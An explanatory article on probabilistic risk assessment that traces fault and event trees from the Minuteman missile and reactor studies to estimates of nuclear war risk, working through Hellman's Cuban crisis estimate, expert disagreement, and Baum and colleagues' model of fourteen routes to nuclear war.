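# Estimating the probability of a catastrophe step by step: fault trees, scenario trees, and their use for nuclear war and AI

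## What these methods are and where they came from

Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, is a way of estimating how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do. The analyst lists the sequences of events that could lead to the disaster, gives each event in a sequence a probability, and combines these into a probability for the disaster. Engineers developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s for missiles and nuclear reactors. Others have since applied it to spacecraft, chemical plants, nuclear war and artificial intelligence.

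These methods are needed when there are too few cases to measure a risk directly. The risk of dying on the road can be calculated from death counts. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of accidents at nuclear power plants, counts 55,791 motor-vehicle deaths in the United States in one year, or about one chance in 4,000 for each person. For reactor meltdowns, the study team had only some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation to examine (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), with no cases of melted fuel. They wrote that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured".

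Two hundred reactor-years without a meltdown proves little about how rare meltdowns are. If they happened once every 100 reactor-years on average, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none in 200. The record can also hardly distinguish a rate of one in a thousand reactor-years from one in a million, which is the difference that matters to people living near the plant.

Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident went badly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts how the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, polled experts in 1957 and estimated roughly one major accident in a million reactor-years, while admitting that no one would ever know the exact figure. In the mid-1960s, a contractor with very limited operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation.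 A second estimate, based partly on judgment and partly on failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in ten quadrillion. The regulator's staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

A meltdown had never happened at a commercial plant, but many of the smaller failures that could lead to one had happened. Pumps fail to start and valves stick often enough for analysts to measure the rates. They can combine these rates to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened, provided that they have found the right chains of failures and that the parts fail in an emergency about as often as the records suggest.

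### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it happens? Each answer is a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p, and a measure x of the damage. The risk is the whole list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

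The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) keeps the three questions and adds a fourth: over what period? The period matters because a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe within a year is a much greater risk than the same chance within a century.

Kaplan and Garrick define risk as probability and consequence together, and reject the common definition of probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person both give one expected death, yet they are plainly different situations. If a summary is necessary, they prefer to sort the scenarios by severity and plot a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. An estimate for a single catastrophe is simpler, because the definition of the catastrophe sets the minimum damage in advance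 and only the scenarios and their probabilities remain to be worked out.

Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a measure of a state of knowledge, so it can apply even to an event that can happen at most once. They define the scale with a lottery in which someone blindfolded draws one coupon from a mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have that the number drawn will be 632 or less. You can use the same scale for a horse race or a war. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they add that two rational people with the same evidence must assign the same probability.

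That last claim describes an ideal. Around 1970, reactor experts argued over how often a reactor would fail to shut itself down when a routine disturbance required it. General Electric put the odds below one in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A consultant to the regulator's advisory committee had counted the ways in which one fault, such as an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect, could disable several safeguards at once. A probability in this field therefore always depends on what the person estimating it knew and thought to include.

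No list of scenarios is complete, either. Kaplan and Garrick acknowledge this and propose adding a category, "other", for everything the analyst has not thought of, and assigning it a probability. The evidence for that probability is that no such scenario has happened yet. This is better than silently assuming zero, but the original difficulty returns, because a short record without such events cannot show that the probability is very small. Kaplan and Garrick also observe that every course of action has unlisted scenarios, including the decision not to build a reactor, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice.

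### Trees that run backward and forward

The *top event* is the catastrophe whose probability the analyst wants to estimate, defined clearly enough to tell whether it has happened. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US nuclear regulator's training text, gives examples ranging from an airliner crash that kills several hundred people to a car that does not start when the driver turns the key.

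A *fault tree* starts from the top event and works backward to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Two kinds of gate connect the events. At an OR gate, any one input is enough. For example, a valve may be shut because the hardware broke, because someone left it shut after a test, or because a technician closed it by mistake during maintenance. At an AND gate, all the inputs must occur. In the handbook's example, a plant loses all its own direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail.

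An *event tree* works forward from an event to its possible outcomes, the reverse of a fault tree. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) asks the analyst to begin by describing how things go when everything works as planned. Any accident must depart from that path at some point, and the departure is called the *initiating event*. The tree then branches according to whether each safeguard works or fails, until every branch reaches an outcome. In an example from the National Academies, the initiating event is an alarm that seems to show an incoming missile, and the analyst traces everything that could follow.

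Analysts often combine the two, using a fault tree to estimate the probability of one branch in an event tree. Kaplan calls both *scenario trees*. A narrower usage, convenient for war and politics, reserves the term for event trees whose branches include events such as crises and decisions, not only equipment failures. The literature is also inconsistent about two other labels. Vesely and colleagues call fault trees deductive and forward-running methods inductive, while the National Academies reverse the labels, although both books describe the same direction of reasoning for each method.

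### Multiplying along a chain

Each branch of an event tree carries a *conditional probability*: the probability of that step given that all the earlier steps in its chain have happened. For three steps A, B and C, the chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Take a plant that needs electricity for its emergency pumps, with invented numbers. In any year there is a 0.1 probability that the outside supply fails (to keep things simple, at most once). Given that, the diesel generator fails to start with probability 0.05. Given both, the battery runs flat before anyone restores power with probability 0.2. The product is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one chance in a thousand each year. The full event tree has four outcomes, and their probabilities add up to one:

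| Outcome in a given year | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supply holds | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| Supply fails, diesel starts | 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Supply and diesel fail, battery lasts | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.004 |
| Supply, diesel and battery all fail | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.001 |

The probability of each step has to be estimated given that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose the battery fails only one time in 100 in routine tests. An analyst who used that figure for the last step would get 0.00005, which is twenty times too low, because routine tests do not take place during a storm that has brought down the power lines, flooded the generator room and blocked the road for the repair crew.

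### From missiles to reactors, and beyond

The first fault trees concerned an accidental missile launch. According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the technique with A. Mearns around 1961 to evaluate the launch controls of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Boeing soon applied it to the whole weapon. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from around 1963, takes its principles from a Bell Laboratories report of September 1962.

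In the plan's worked example, an inadvertent launch means at least that the silo cover comes off and the first stage ignites. The engineers identify three ways this could happen. A fault could start the proper launch sequence from the beginning. Random failures could set off the launch events without the sequence. Or the sequence could start partway through, after random failures had produced the effects of the skipped steps. Vesely and colleagues note that the Minuteman analysts needed only three trees, one for each undesired event, to cover the whole complex system. By about 1966, according to Ericson, Boeing was also using fault trees on commercial aircraft.

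Nuclear regulators had a more political reason to take up the method. Their 1957 report had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, and opponents of nuclear power quoted it for years. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to state how likely such accidents were, as well as how much harm they could do. According to Wellock, Stephen Hanauer, one of the Commission's advisers, wondered "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" when he met the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan a new study.

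Rasmussen's team of 60 people spent three years and about four million dollars on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study, usually called WASH-1400, which was published in October 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of its kind. Critics fiercely attacked its calculations and its comparisons with other dangers, leading the Commission to partly reject it in 1979. Later that year, the accident at Three Mile Island involved weaknesses the team had identified, which restored much of the study's credibility.

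NASA later used the method on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station. According to the National Academies, managers did not always act on the results, and recommendations in one existing analysis could have reduced the risk of the Columbia accident. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, also lists chemical processing and pharmaceuticals among the industries that use the method.

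In the 1980s analysts returned to nuclear weapons, this time to study the danger that false alarms might lead a government to launch them. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and a colleague published a reliability model of American nuclear command and control in 1985. In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work in cryptography, put forward a short step-by-step estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war. In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published the first fault tree for a catastrophe caused by AI.

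The method is harder to apply in these later uses than it was for the missile. Boeing's engineers could look up the failure rates of electronic parts. For nuclear war, the National Academies list the major challenges as identifying the scenarios and assessing their probabilities and consequences, which are all three parts of the triplet.

### What the result is for

Boeing asked its analysts to find the probabilities of inadvertent and faulty launches, identify the failures that contributed too much to them, and recommend corrections. People still want the same three results from a tree: a probability, a ranking of the routes to the event, and a comparison of remedies.

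Suppose the power plant has a second route to losing all power, a fire in the switch room, with a yearly probability of 0.0002. The two routes meet at an OR gate, and because their probabilities are so small, adding them is accurate enough and gives a total of 0.0012. The battery route ranks first, with five-sixths of that total. To compare remedies, the analyst recalculates the tree with each one in place and sees how much the total falls. A larger battery that halves the probability of the last step lowers the total by 0.0005, while a sprinkler system that removes the fire risk entirely lowers it by only 0.0002. If the two cost the same, the battery is the better purchase, even though half the risk from its route remains.

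A tree can rank routes and remedies correctly even when its inputs are too rough to give a reliable total. If the outside supply fails half as often as the analyst assumed, the total drops from 0.0012 to 0.0007, but the battery route still ranks first and the larger battery is still the better buy. If the supply fails a tenth as often, both conclusions reverse. The analyst can find the point where they change by trying other values. According to Wellock, reactor engineers in the 1960s distrusted the overall probabilities from their fault trees and used the trees only to compare variations of a design.

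None of the three products determines whether a risk is acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes one on only for its benefits. By their reasoning, a yearly probability of 0.0012 might be acceptable if the only remedy were closing the plant, but unacceptable if the remedy were a larger battery that cost very little.

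## A four-step estimate of nuclear war, worked through

The power plant example multiplied invented probabilities along a chain, which is easy. An estimate for nuclear war needs real probabilities, and these are hard to find because some of the steps have never happened.

Hellman (2008), in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, made a first attempt to estimate how often deterrence might fail, having found no earlier estimate. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. He worked alone and kept the task manageable by studying only one route to war, a crisis between Washington and Moscow over Cuba. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles on the island. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the two sides came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not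 to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove similar American missiles from Turkey.

### The four steps

Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains each number to his Stanford students.

| Step | Probability | Basis | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event occurs that could set off a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Record: 3 events in 50 years | 6% a year |
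| The event becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | Record: 1 of the 3 did | 2% a year |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Judgement | 0.2% to 1% a year |
| That use grows into full-scale nuclear war | 10% to 50% | Judgement | 0.02% to 0.5% a year |

The low end is 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, and the high end is 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. Over a 78-year life, the risk of full-scale war is between 1.5% and about one in three.

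Hellman counts three initiating events in the 50 years from 1960 to 2010. The first was the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, which helped bring about the 1962 crisis. The second came in the 1980s, when President Reagan threatened to blockade Cuba again, which would have broken one of the concessions that ended the crisis. The third was the American plan in the 2000s to put missile defences in Eastern Europe. The Russians hinted in 2008 that they might respond by basing bombers on Cuba, and an American general warned that this would cross "a red line".

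Counting more or fewer such events would not change the result, as long as only one became a crisis. Three events in 50 years give 3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50, and six would give 6/50 × 1/6 = 1/50. The historical half of the estimate therefore depends only on there having been one Cuban crisis in 50 years. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a later chapter in a book from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Hellman merges the two steps into a single rate of major crises. He says that having fewer numbers to choose leaves less room for error and unconscious bias.

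One event is also very little data. Hellman thinks someone could argue for 1% or 4% a year instead of 2%. A standard 95% confidence interval for a rate based on one event in 50 years is far wider, from about 0.05% to 11% a year.

### The odds in October 1962

No country has used a nuclear weapon against an opponent who could retaliate with one, so there is no historical record from which to estimate the probability that a crisis leads to nuclear use. Hellman instead drew on the judgements of people who had managed the 1962 crisis. Kennedy later put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled fearing, as he left the White House one evening, that he would never see another Saturday night. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the odds at no more than one in 100. Douglas Dillon, another adviser, said that he and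 others had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

Together, these statements support a range from 1% to 50%. Hellman raised the bottom to 10% because of two facts that the Americans did not know at the time. Soviet submarines near the blockade carried nuclear torpedoes. When American destroyers dropped small depth charges to force one of them to the surface, its captain reportedly ordered his crew to ready its nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. This came out only in 2002. The Americans learned in 1992 that the Soviet forces on Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Kennedy and most of his advisers had at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and a speech announcing the strikes was drafted. McNamara later said that the invading troops would "almost surely" have met nuclear fire.

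These discoveries make Bundy's confidence look misplaced, but they do not determine the odds. In *Framing the Questions*, the opening chapter of the same Johns Hopkins book, Scouras points out that Kennedy and Bundy could have allowed for such dangers without knowing the details. He thinks the current evidence can support either man's figure. Bundy gave his estimate in 1988, 26 years after the crisis, when he knew it had ended well.

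Kennedy's figure also refers to war, without specifying nuclear war. Hellman suspects that he meant full-scale nuclear war, since he had ordered the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone. If so, his odds already cover the last two steps in the table, and multiplying by another 10% to 50% makes the result too low. Hellman kept the extra factor so as not to seem alarmist. Without it, Kennedy's odds and a 2% yearly chance of a crisis give 0.7% to 1% a year. Bundy's odds give at most 0.02%. The published range of 0.02% to 0.5% thus has Bundy's figure at its lower end and stops short of Kennedy's. (The later chapter recalls the 2008 range for nuclear use as 1% to 50%, but the published product works only with 10% to 50%.)

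The odds from 1962 may not apply to a crisis today, but Hellman expects little improvement in them. Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles secret for almost a week, and one of his advisers, George Ball, said later that a decision within the first 48 hours would almost certainly have been the wrong one. A president today might not have that long. Nuclear weapons now have better locks, but Hellman recounts that for years the US Air Force set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, because it worried more about delay than about unauthorised use.

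### From a lower bound to 1% a year

In 2008, Hellman described his result as a lower bound because it covers only one way that deterrence could fail. Crises over Berlin or Georgia, or a war between India and Pakistan that drew in larger powers, would add to the risk.

That holds only if the Cuban figures are not too high, and they might be, because Hellman chose Cuba as the site of the worst crisis of the nuclear age. By his count, it was the only crisis of that severity anywhere in 66 years, so a rate of one in 50 years for Cuba alone already accounts for every such crisis in the world. Adding a similar rate for Berlin would assume crises that did not happen. The estimate still leaves out lesser crises, accidents and wars between other nuclear states.

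His later and better-known figure is 1% a year from all causes. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, argues for it by trying out round numbers and eliminating those that seem impossible. He credits Scouras with persuading him that this simpler argument suited a first estimate better than adding up the routes to war, which he did not do. Adding them up would produce 1% if all the routes together carried between two and 50 times the risk from Cuba.

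He argues that a rate of 10% a year is too high because the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would be 0.9⁶⁰, or less than one in 500. A rate of 0.1% is too low because the world could then expect to last about 1,000 years under present conditions before a full-scale war. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises, and he doubts that the world would survive them all. That leaves 1%, by which he means anything from about 0.3% to 3%.

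The case against 10% is strong because it relies only on the fact that no such war has happened. That fact is only weak evidence about the lower rates. The chance of 60 peaceful years is 16% at a rate of 3% a year, 55% at 1%, and 94% at 0.1%. Hellman's case against 0.1% therefore depends entirely on how dangerous he thinks a major crisis is. The table below assumes one such crisis every 66 years and no other cause of war.

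| Chance that a crisis like 1962 ends in full-scale war | Resulting rate of full-scale war |
|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy's upper figure) | 0.015% a year |
| 6.6% | 0.1% a year |
| 20% | 0.3% a year |
| 33% to 50% (Kennedy, if he meant full-scale war) | 0.5% to 0.76% a year |
| 66% | 1% a year |

If major crises were the only danger, and each had less than a 6.6% chance of ending in full-scale war, the rate of such wars would be below 0.1%. For the rate to reach 1%, either that chance would have to be higher than Kennedy's estimate, or lesser crises and accidents, which Hellman lists but does not quantify, would have to add substantially to the risk. Ruling out 0.1% and 10% also leaves every value in between, including 0.2% and 5%, and Hellman's 1% is the round number in the middle.

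Hellman reports that he has informally asked roughly 1,000 people, and that the vast majority agreed that 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low. Many people evidently share his intuition about the lower figure, but few of them can have had better evidence for it than he did.

### The 2022 update

In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) put the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 would escalate to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%. At exactly 10%, the calculation above gives a rate of 0.15% a year, closer to the 0.1% he rejects than to the 1% he defends.

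He kept 1% a year for the period between the Cold War and the invasion, and compared it to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years. Each pull of the trigger has a one-in-six, or 17%, chance of firing the gun, which is about 1.1% a year when spread over 15 years. He estimated that the risk during the war in Ukraine was equivalent to about one pull a year.

That is a fifteenfold increase, to a rate well above the 10% he had called too high. Both claims can be true, because he rejected 10% as a long-run average, and the risk is concentrated in short periods. He thinks the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He gives no calculation for the new figure, but supports it with the course of the war, including American intelligence that helped Ukraine sink the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet, and with proposals for American conventional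 strikes on Russian forces if Russia used a nuclear weapon. Even at one pull a year, the chance of three years without a nuclear war is 58%, so a few years without one would be only weak evidence against his estimate.

### What near misses prove

Hellman knows that a long peace is weak evidence, so he tries to learn more from the record by comparing each year of the nuclear age to a coin toss that has so far come up tails, meaning no war. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before it fell, we should be less confident that the next toss will be tails. He makes the same argument about the Concorde airliner, whose tyres had burst many times before one burst led to a fatal crash.

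Not everyone agrees that nuclear war was close in 1962. Toton and Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, note that the Defense Department and the US Air Force reviewed their own performance that year and judged it excellent. On that view, the dangerous incidents were manageable, or too unlikely to escalate to matter much. In August 1962, for instance, the crew of an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons made a navigational error over Alaska and flew about 1,300 miles on a course towards Soviet territory. A ground station detected the error and turned them back about 300 miles from Soviet airspace. You can read this as a small mistake that nearly started a war or as a safeguard that worked. Toton and Scouras add that nobody has assessed how likely such incidents were to escalate.

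The submarine raises the same difficulty. Hellman thinks a probability of around 25% that the crew would have fired the torpedo "would not be unreasonable", since one of the two officers in the argument wanted to use it. According to Scouras, Soviet procedure required three senior officers to agree before a launch. An analyst who attributes the refusal to luck in who was on board will accept something like Hellman's figure, while one who attributes it to the procedure will choose a much lower one. Only one crew faced this decision, so the analyst has to rely on judgment instead of counting how many crews fired.

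Near misses are better evidence of how often the world comes close to nuclear war. Andrew Bennett, in the Johns Hopkins book, warns that secrecy leaves the list of known incidents biased and incomplete, but argues that a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk. Calculating a yearly probability of war from that list also requires an estimate of how likely each incident was to escalate to war.

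Ward Wilson, in a 2013 post on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk, wants to classify the crises differently. He writes that investigators reconstruct a crashed airliner from its fragments, while scholars of nuclear weapons have ignored what look to him like clear failures of deterrence. If deterrence was meant to prevent crises like that of 1962, it has already failed, and there are cases to study. Studying them would help with the step from event to crisis, but it would not provide a probability for the step from crisis to nuclear use, where Kennedy's and Bundy's odds differ by a factor of at least 33.

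### Estimates from zero to certainty

Larger groups of experts disagree even more widely. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked specialists to estimate the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Lugar's report highlighted the average, 29%, equivalent to about 3.4% a year. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, objects that an average hides the main finding, that the experts did not agree. The most common range, 1% to 9%, included only 18 of the answers. Lugar's office did not ask for the experts' reasoning or try to control for bias, and Scouras doubts that anyone is an expert on everything the question involves.

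No such attack took place in those ten years, so the specialists who answered 100% were wrong, but a forecast of 29% is consistent with that outcome.

Scouras also collected estimates by individuals, most of them about nuclear terrorism. In 2004 William Perry, a former defence secretary, gave even odds of a terrorist nuclear explosion within a decade, and in 2005 the weapons analyst David Albright gave less than 1%. The physicist Richard Garwin said in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 10% to 20% a year. None has happened in the 19 years since. The chance of that would be about 14% at Garwin's lower figure and just over 1% at his higher one, which is evidence against his estimate. The individual estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions, some about a single attempt and others about a year or a decade. Scouras also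 noticed that intuitive answers tend to be either 1% or 50%, which suggests that people cannot judge this kind of risk very precisely. He concludes that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by asking about precisely defined events. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) argue in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that such forecasts can help governments understand and manage escalation. Forecasters can also check their answers against what happened if the events are fairly common, such as border clashes or missile tests. But like Hellman, they have no outcomes to learn from when they estimate the probability of full-scale nuclear war.

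### Whether an order of magnitude is enough

Hellman responds to the disagreement by arguing that policy does not need a precise number. He thinks people could accept a risk of one in 100 million a year, which would be comparable to the risk from an asteroid large enough to cause extinction. At 1% a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to experience a nuclear war. Even 0.1% a year would add up to almost 10% over a century. He compares these figures with the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure at a modern nuclear power plant, which he puts below 0.0001%. His 2008 range corresponds to living among 200 to 5,000 such plants. In a post for the Federation of American Scientists, he uses a standard from a 1957 report on accidental nuclear explosions to derive an acceptable rate of about 0.0005% a year for full-scale war.

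The reply works well against critics who dispute Hellman's estimate by a factor of ten. Even a risk of 0.01% a year, a hundredth of his figure, is 20 times above that standard. Bundy's odds also give a risk above it, up to 0.015% a year from major crises alone. To call the present risk acceptable, a critic would have to argue that crises like that of 1962 are far rarer or far safer than even Bundy supposed, or reject the standard. People who believe that nuclear weapons have prevented large conventional wars may well reject it, because they would weigh the risk against the lives they think deterrence has saved.

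A government can know that the risk is too high without knowing how to lower it. Hellman accepts that opponents of proposals such as retiring land-based missiles expect those proposals to make war more likely. Scouras raises the same problem with cutting arsenals, which would make the worst possible war less destructive but might also make leaders less afraid of starting one. To choose between such policies, an analyst has to estimate how each would affect the individual steps, which can't be done from a single figure of 1% a year.

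## Defining the catastrophe and drawing the tree

Comparing policies step by step requires a tree, and the event must be defined before anyone can draw one. "Nuclear war" could mean one bomb dropped on a ship or the destruction of several countries, and the period considered could be this year or any time in the future.

### Stating the top event

A usable top event specifies a threshold and a period. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets a low threshold: one state attacks another with nuclear weapons. It excludes nuclear terrorism, accidental explosions and launches that a state's leaders did not authorise, unless one of these starts a nuclear war between states. It also recommends choosing a definite period and estimating the probability of at least one war in it, because a large enough first war might be the last. A complete top event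 could read: "Between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036, at least one state attacks another with a nuclear weapon."

Borderline cases show whether the wording of a definition is precise enough. In the 1980s South Africa planned to explode a nuclear bomb as a demonstration if it came under attack. An explosion at its own test site would not be an attack on another state, so an analyst who wants to include it in the definition has to say so. In 1982 British aircraft carriers sailed for the Falklands War with nuclear depth charges on board. Using one against an Argentine submarine would have counted as nuclear war, even if only the submarine's crew had died.

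The choice of definition can change the answer more than any argument over the steps, so two people who agree about every step could still quote very different figures for "the nuclear risk". If each of the two uncertain steps in Hellman's Cuban estimate has a 20% probability, the yearly probability is 0.08% for full-scale war and 0.4% for the first use of a nuclear weapon. Baum and colleagues also cite a 2006 model by Matthew Bunn that puts nuclear terrorism at 3.4% a year, a figure meant only as one reasonable possibility. Adding it to the chance of first use gives 3.8%, nearly 50 times the figure for full-scale war.

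The probability also depends on the period it covers. At a constant rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one war is 9.5% over a decade and 63% over a century.

Vesely and colleagues warn that an analysis becomes unmanageable if its top event is too general, and gives too narrow a view if the top event is too specific. "A nuclear weapon explodes somewhere, for any reason" would require the analyst to study terrorists, accidents and governments all at once. "The United States and Russia fight a nuclear war over Cuba" is manageable but leaves out most of what people fear.

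### A small fault tree

The analyst then decides whether to work backward from the catastrophe, using a fault tree, or forward from an initiating event. Working backward is easier when the system has a known list of parts and the failure is easy to specify. Working forward is better when a familiar event starts the sequence, the order of later events matters, and several outcomes are possible. The National Academies consider fault trees generally unnecessary outside engineered systems. Hellman's estimate works forward.

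The handbook by Vesely and colleagues became the leading technical source on fault tree analysis, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). In one of its examples, water flows to a reactor through a single valve and two pumps, and either pump is enough on its own. The top event is that no water reaches the reactor. An OR gate directly below it has two inputs: the valve is stuck shut, or neither pump is running. The second input has an AND gate below it, whose inputs are the failures of pump 1 and pump 2.

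At each level, the analyst should look for the immediate cause rather than the root cause. Someone who jumps from "no water" straight to "a technician forgot to reopen the valve" will probably miss the other ways a valve can end up shut.

A *minimal cut set* is a set of failures that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. This tree has two minimal cut sets, the valve alone and the two pumps together. If the valve and pump 1 both failed, the water would also stop, but that set is not minimal because the valve failure is enough by itself.

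Suppose that, when the reactor needs water, the valve is stuck with probability 0.001 and each pump fails independently with probability 0.05. Both pumps fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Adding the valve's 0.001 gives about 0.0035.

The cut sets also show what to fix. A third pump would reduce the pumps' share to 0.000125 and the total to about 0.0011. The total would stay above 0.001 no matter how many more pumps the owner bought, because the valve has no backup.

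Two analysts' trees for the same system may look quite different, but they are equivalent if they have the same minimal cut sets.

### Joining the two kinds of tree

Reactor studies use an event tree for the whole accident, such as one that begins with a broken pipe, and a separate fault tree for each safeguard. The safeguard's failure is the top event of its fault tree, which supplies the probability for the matching branch of the event tree.

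Multiplying the probabilities can give a badly wrong answer when systems share a part. Suppose the plant has a second cooling system with two pumps of its own, and the fuel melts only if both systems fail. If each system fails with probability 0.0035, multiplying gives 0.0035 × 0.0035, or about 0.000012, for the chance that both fail. That figure can be far too low if both systems draw their water through the same valve, because a failure of the valve would disable both.

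To handle this, the analyst places the two fault trees under one AND gate and works out the cut sets again. Write V for the valve and P1 to P4 for the pumps:

(V or P1·P2) and (V or P3·P4)

Multiplying out gives four combinations: V, V·P3·P4, V·P1·P2, and P1·P2·P3·P4. The analyst strikes out the middle two because V is enough on its own. The remaining cut sets are the valve alone, at 0.001, and all four pumps, at about 0.000006. The true probability is therefore about 0.001, which is about 80 times the first answer. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the fuel melts about once in a million years rather than once in 80 million.

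### Branches that cover every case once

The branches at each fork of an event tree must be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so that their probabilities add up to one.

Suppose an analyst thinks a crisis can end in a deal, in one side backing down, or in war. The first two can happen together, as they did in the 1962 crisis. If the true probabilities are 60% for a deal, 50% for backing down and 10% for war, with 20% of crises ending in both a deal and one side backing down, the three figures add up to 120%. Scaling them down to total 100% wrongly lowers the probability of war to 8.3%, because only the two peaceful outcomes overlap.

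If an analyst leaves out a possible ending and scales up the others to total 100%, their probabilities will be too high. For example, if 20% of crises drag on unresolved, 70% end peacefully and 10% end in war, leaving out the unresolved crises raises the estimated probability of war to 12.5%.

Yes-or-no questions avoid both errors. The first might be whether fighting breaks out within a year, and the second, if it does not, whether the two sides sign an agreement. Three such questions give up to eight combinations of answers, and every possible course of events fits exactly one of them.

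Some forks have more outcomes than anyone can list, so they need an "everything else" branch, which corresponds to Kaplan and Garrick's category "other". In an example from Vesely and colleagues, the failures in the tree have probabilities of about one in 1,000, and the analyst has left out others of about one in 10,000. Duplicating every safeguard in the tree lowers the calculated probability to one in a million, but the omitted failures remain as likely as before, so the system is a hundred times less safe than the calculation suggests. When an analysis produces a probability such as 10⁻¹⁶, Vesely and colleagues conclude that the system will fail in some way the analyst did not consider.

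An "everything else" branch with a probability of one in 10,000 would have kept the total from falling that far. That figure would be a guess, and probably too low, because people in experiments tend to underestimate the probability of what a tree leaves out.

### How fine to cut the steps

Vesely and colleagues advise ending each branch of the tree at the level where data exist. Reactor analysts have failure records for whole pumps, so they gain little by dividing a pump into its bolts and seals.

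A coarse step can hide something important, though. The handbook describes two amplifiers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. If either is enough, and the analyst records only "amplifier fails", the calculated probability of losing both is one in a million. But about 5% of failures are short circuits, and a short circuit in either amplifier disables both. Another 5% are of 28 rarer kinds, which the analysts cautiously assume to be just as bad. The probability of losing both is then 2 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 200 times higher. The analysts divided "amplifier fails" by effect, but kept the 28 rare kinds together because studying each one would have been a lot of work for little benefit.

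For war and politics, it also makes sense to divide a step when its parts have different remedies. Baum and colleagues separate false alarms caused by military exercises from those caused by civilian events such as scientific rocket launches. Governments can cancel provocative exercises when tensions are high, but for civilian events the main remedy is better monitoring. But each added step needs its own probability, which may be harder to find than the probability of the step it replaced.

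### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

Hellman followed one route to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues tried to include all the important routes and found 14. Their model starts from nuclear war and works back to its sources, as a fault tree does, but each route runs forward from an initiating event.

They first divide nuclear wars by what the attacking government believes. In an intended first strike, it knows that no one has attacked it with nuclear weapons, but it feels threatened and decides to use its own. In a mistaken retaliation, it wrongly believes that another state has already attacked, and its response is in fact the first strike. The yearly rate of nuclear war is the sum of the two:

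λ_NW = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

Here λ_T is the yearly rate of threatening events, and P_T is the chance that one of them leads to an intended first strike. λ_F is the yearly rate of false beliefs about an attack, and P_F is the chance that one of these leads to a mistaken retaliation.

The intended strikes fall into six classes. They may begin with a war that a nuclear-armed state fights directly, a proxy war in which it supports another party, or a crisis without fighting. In each case the escalation may be deliberate or inadvertent. The mistaken retaliations fall into eight classes, four that begin with a real nuclear explosion and four that begin with a false alarm.

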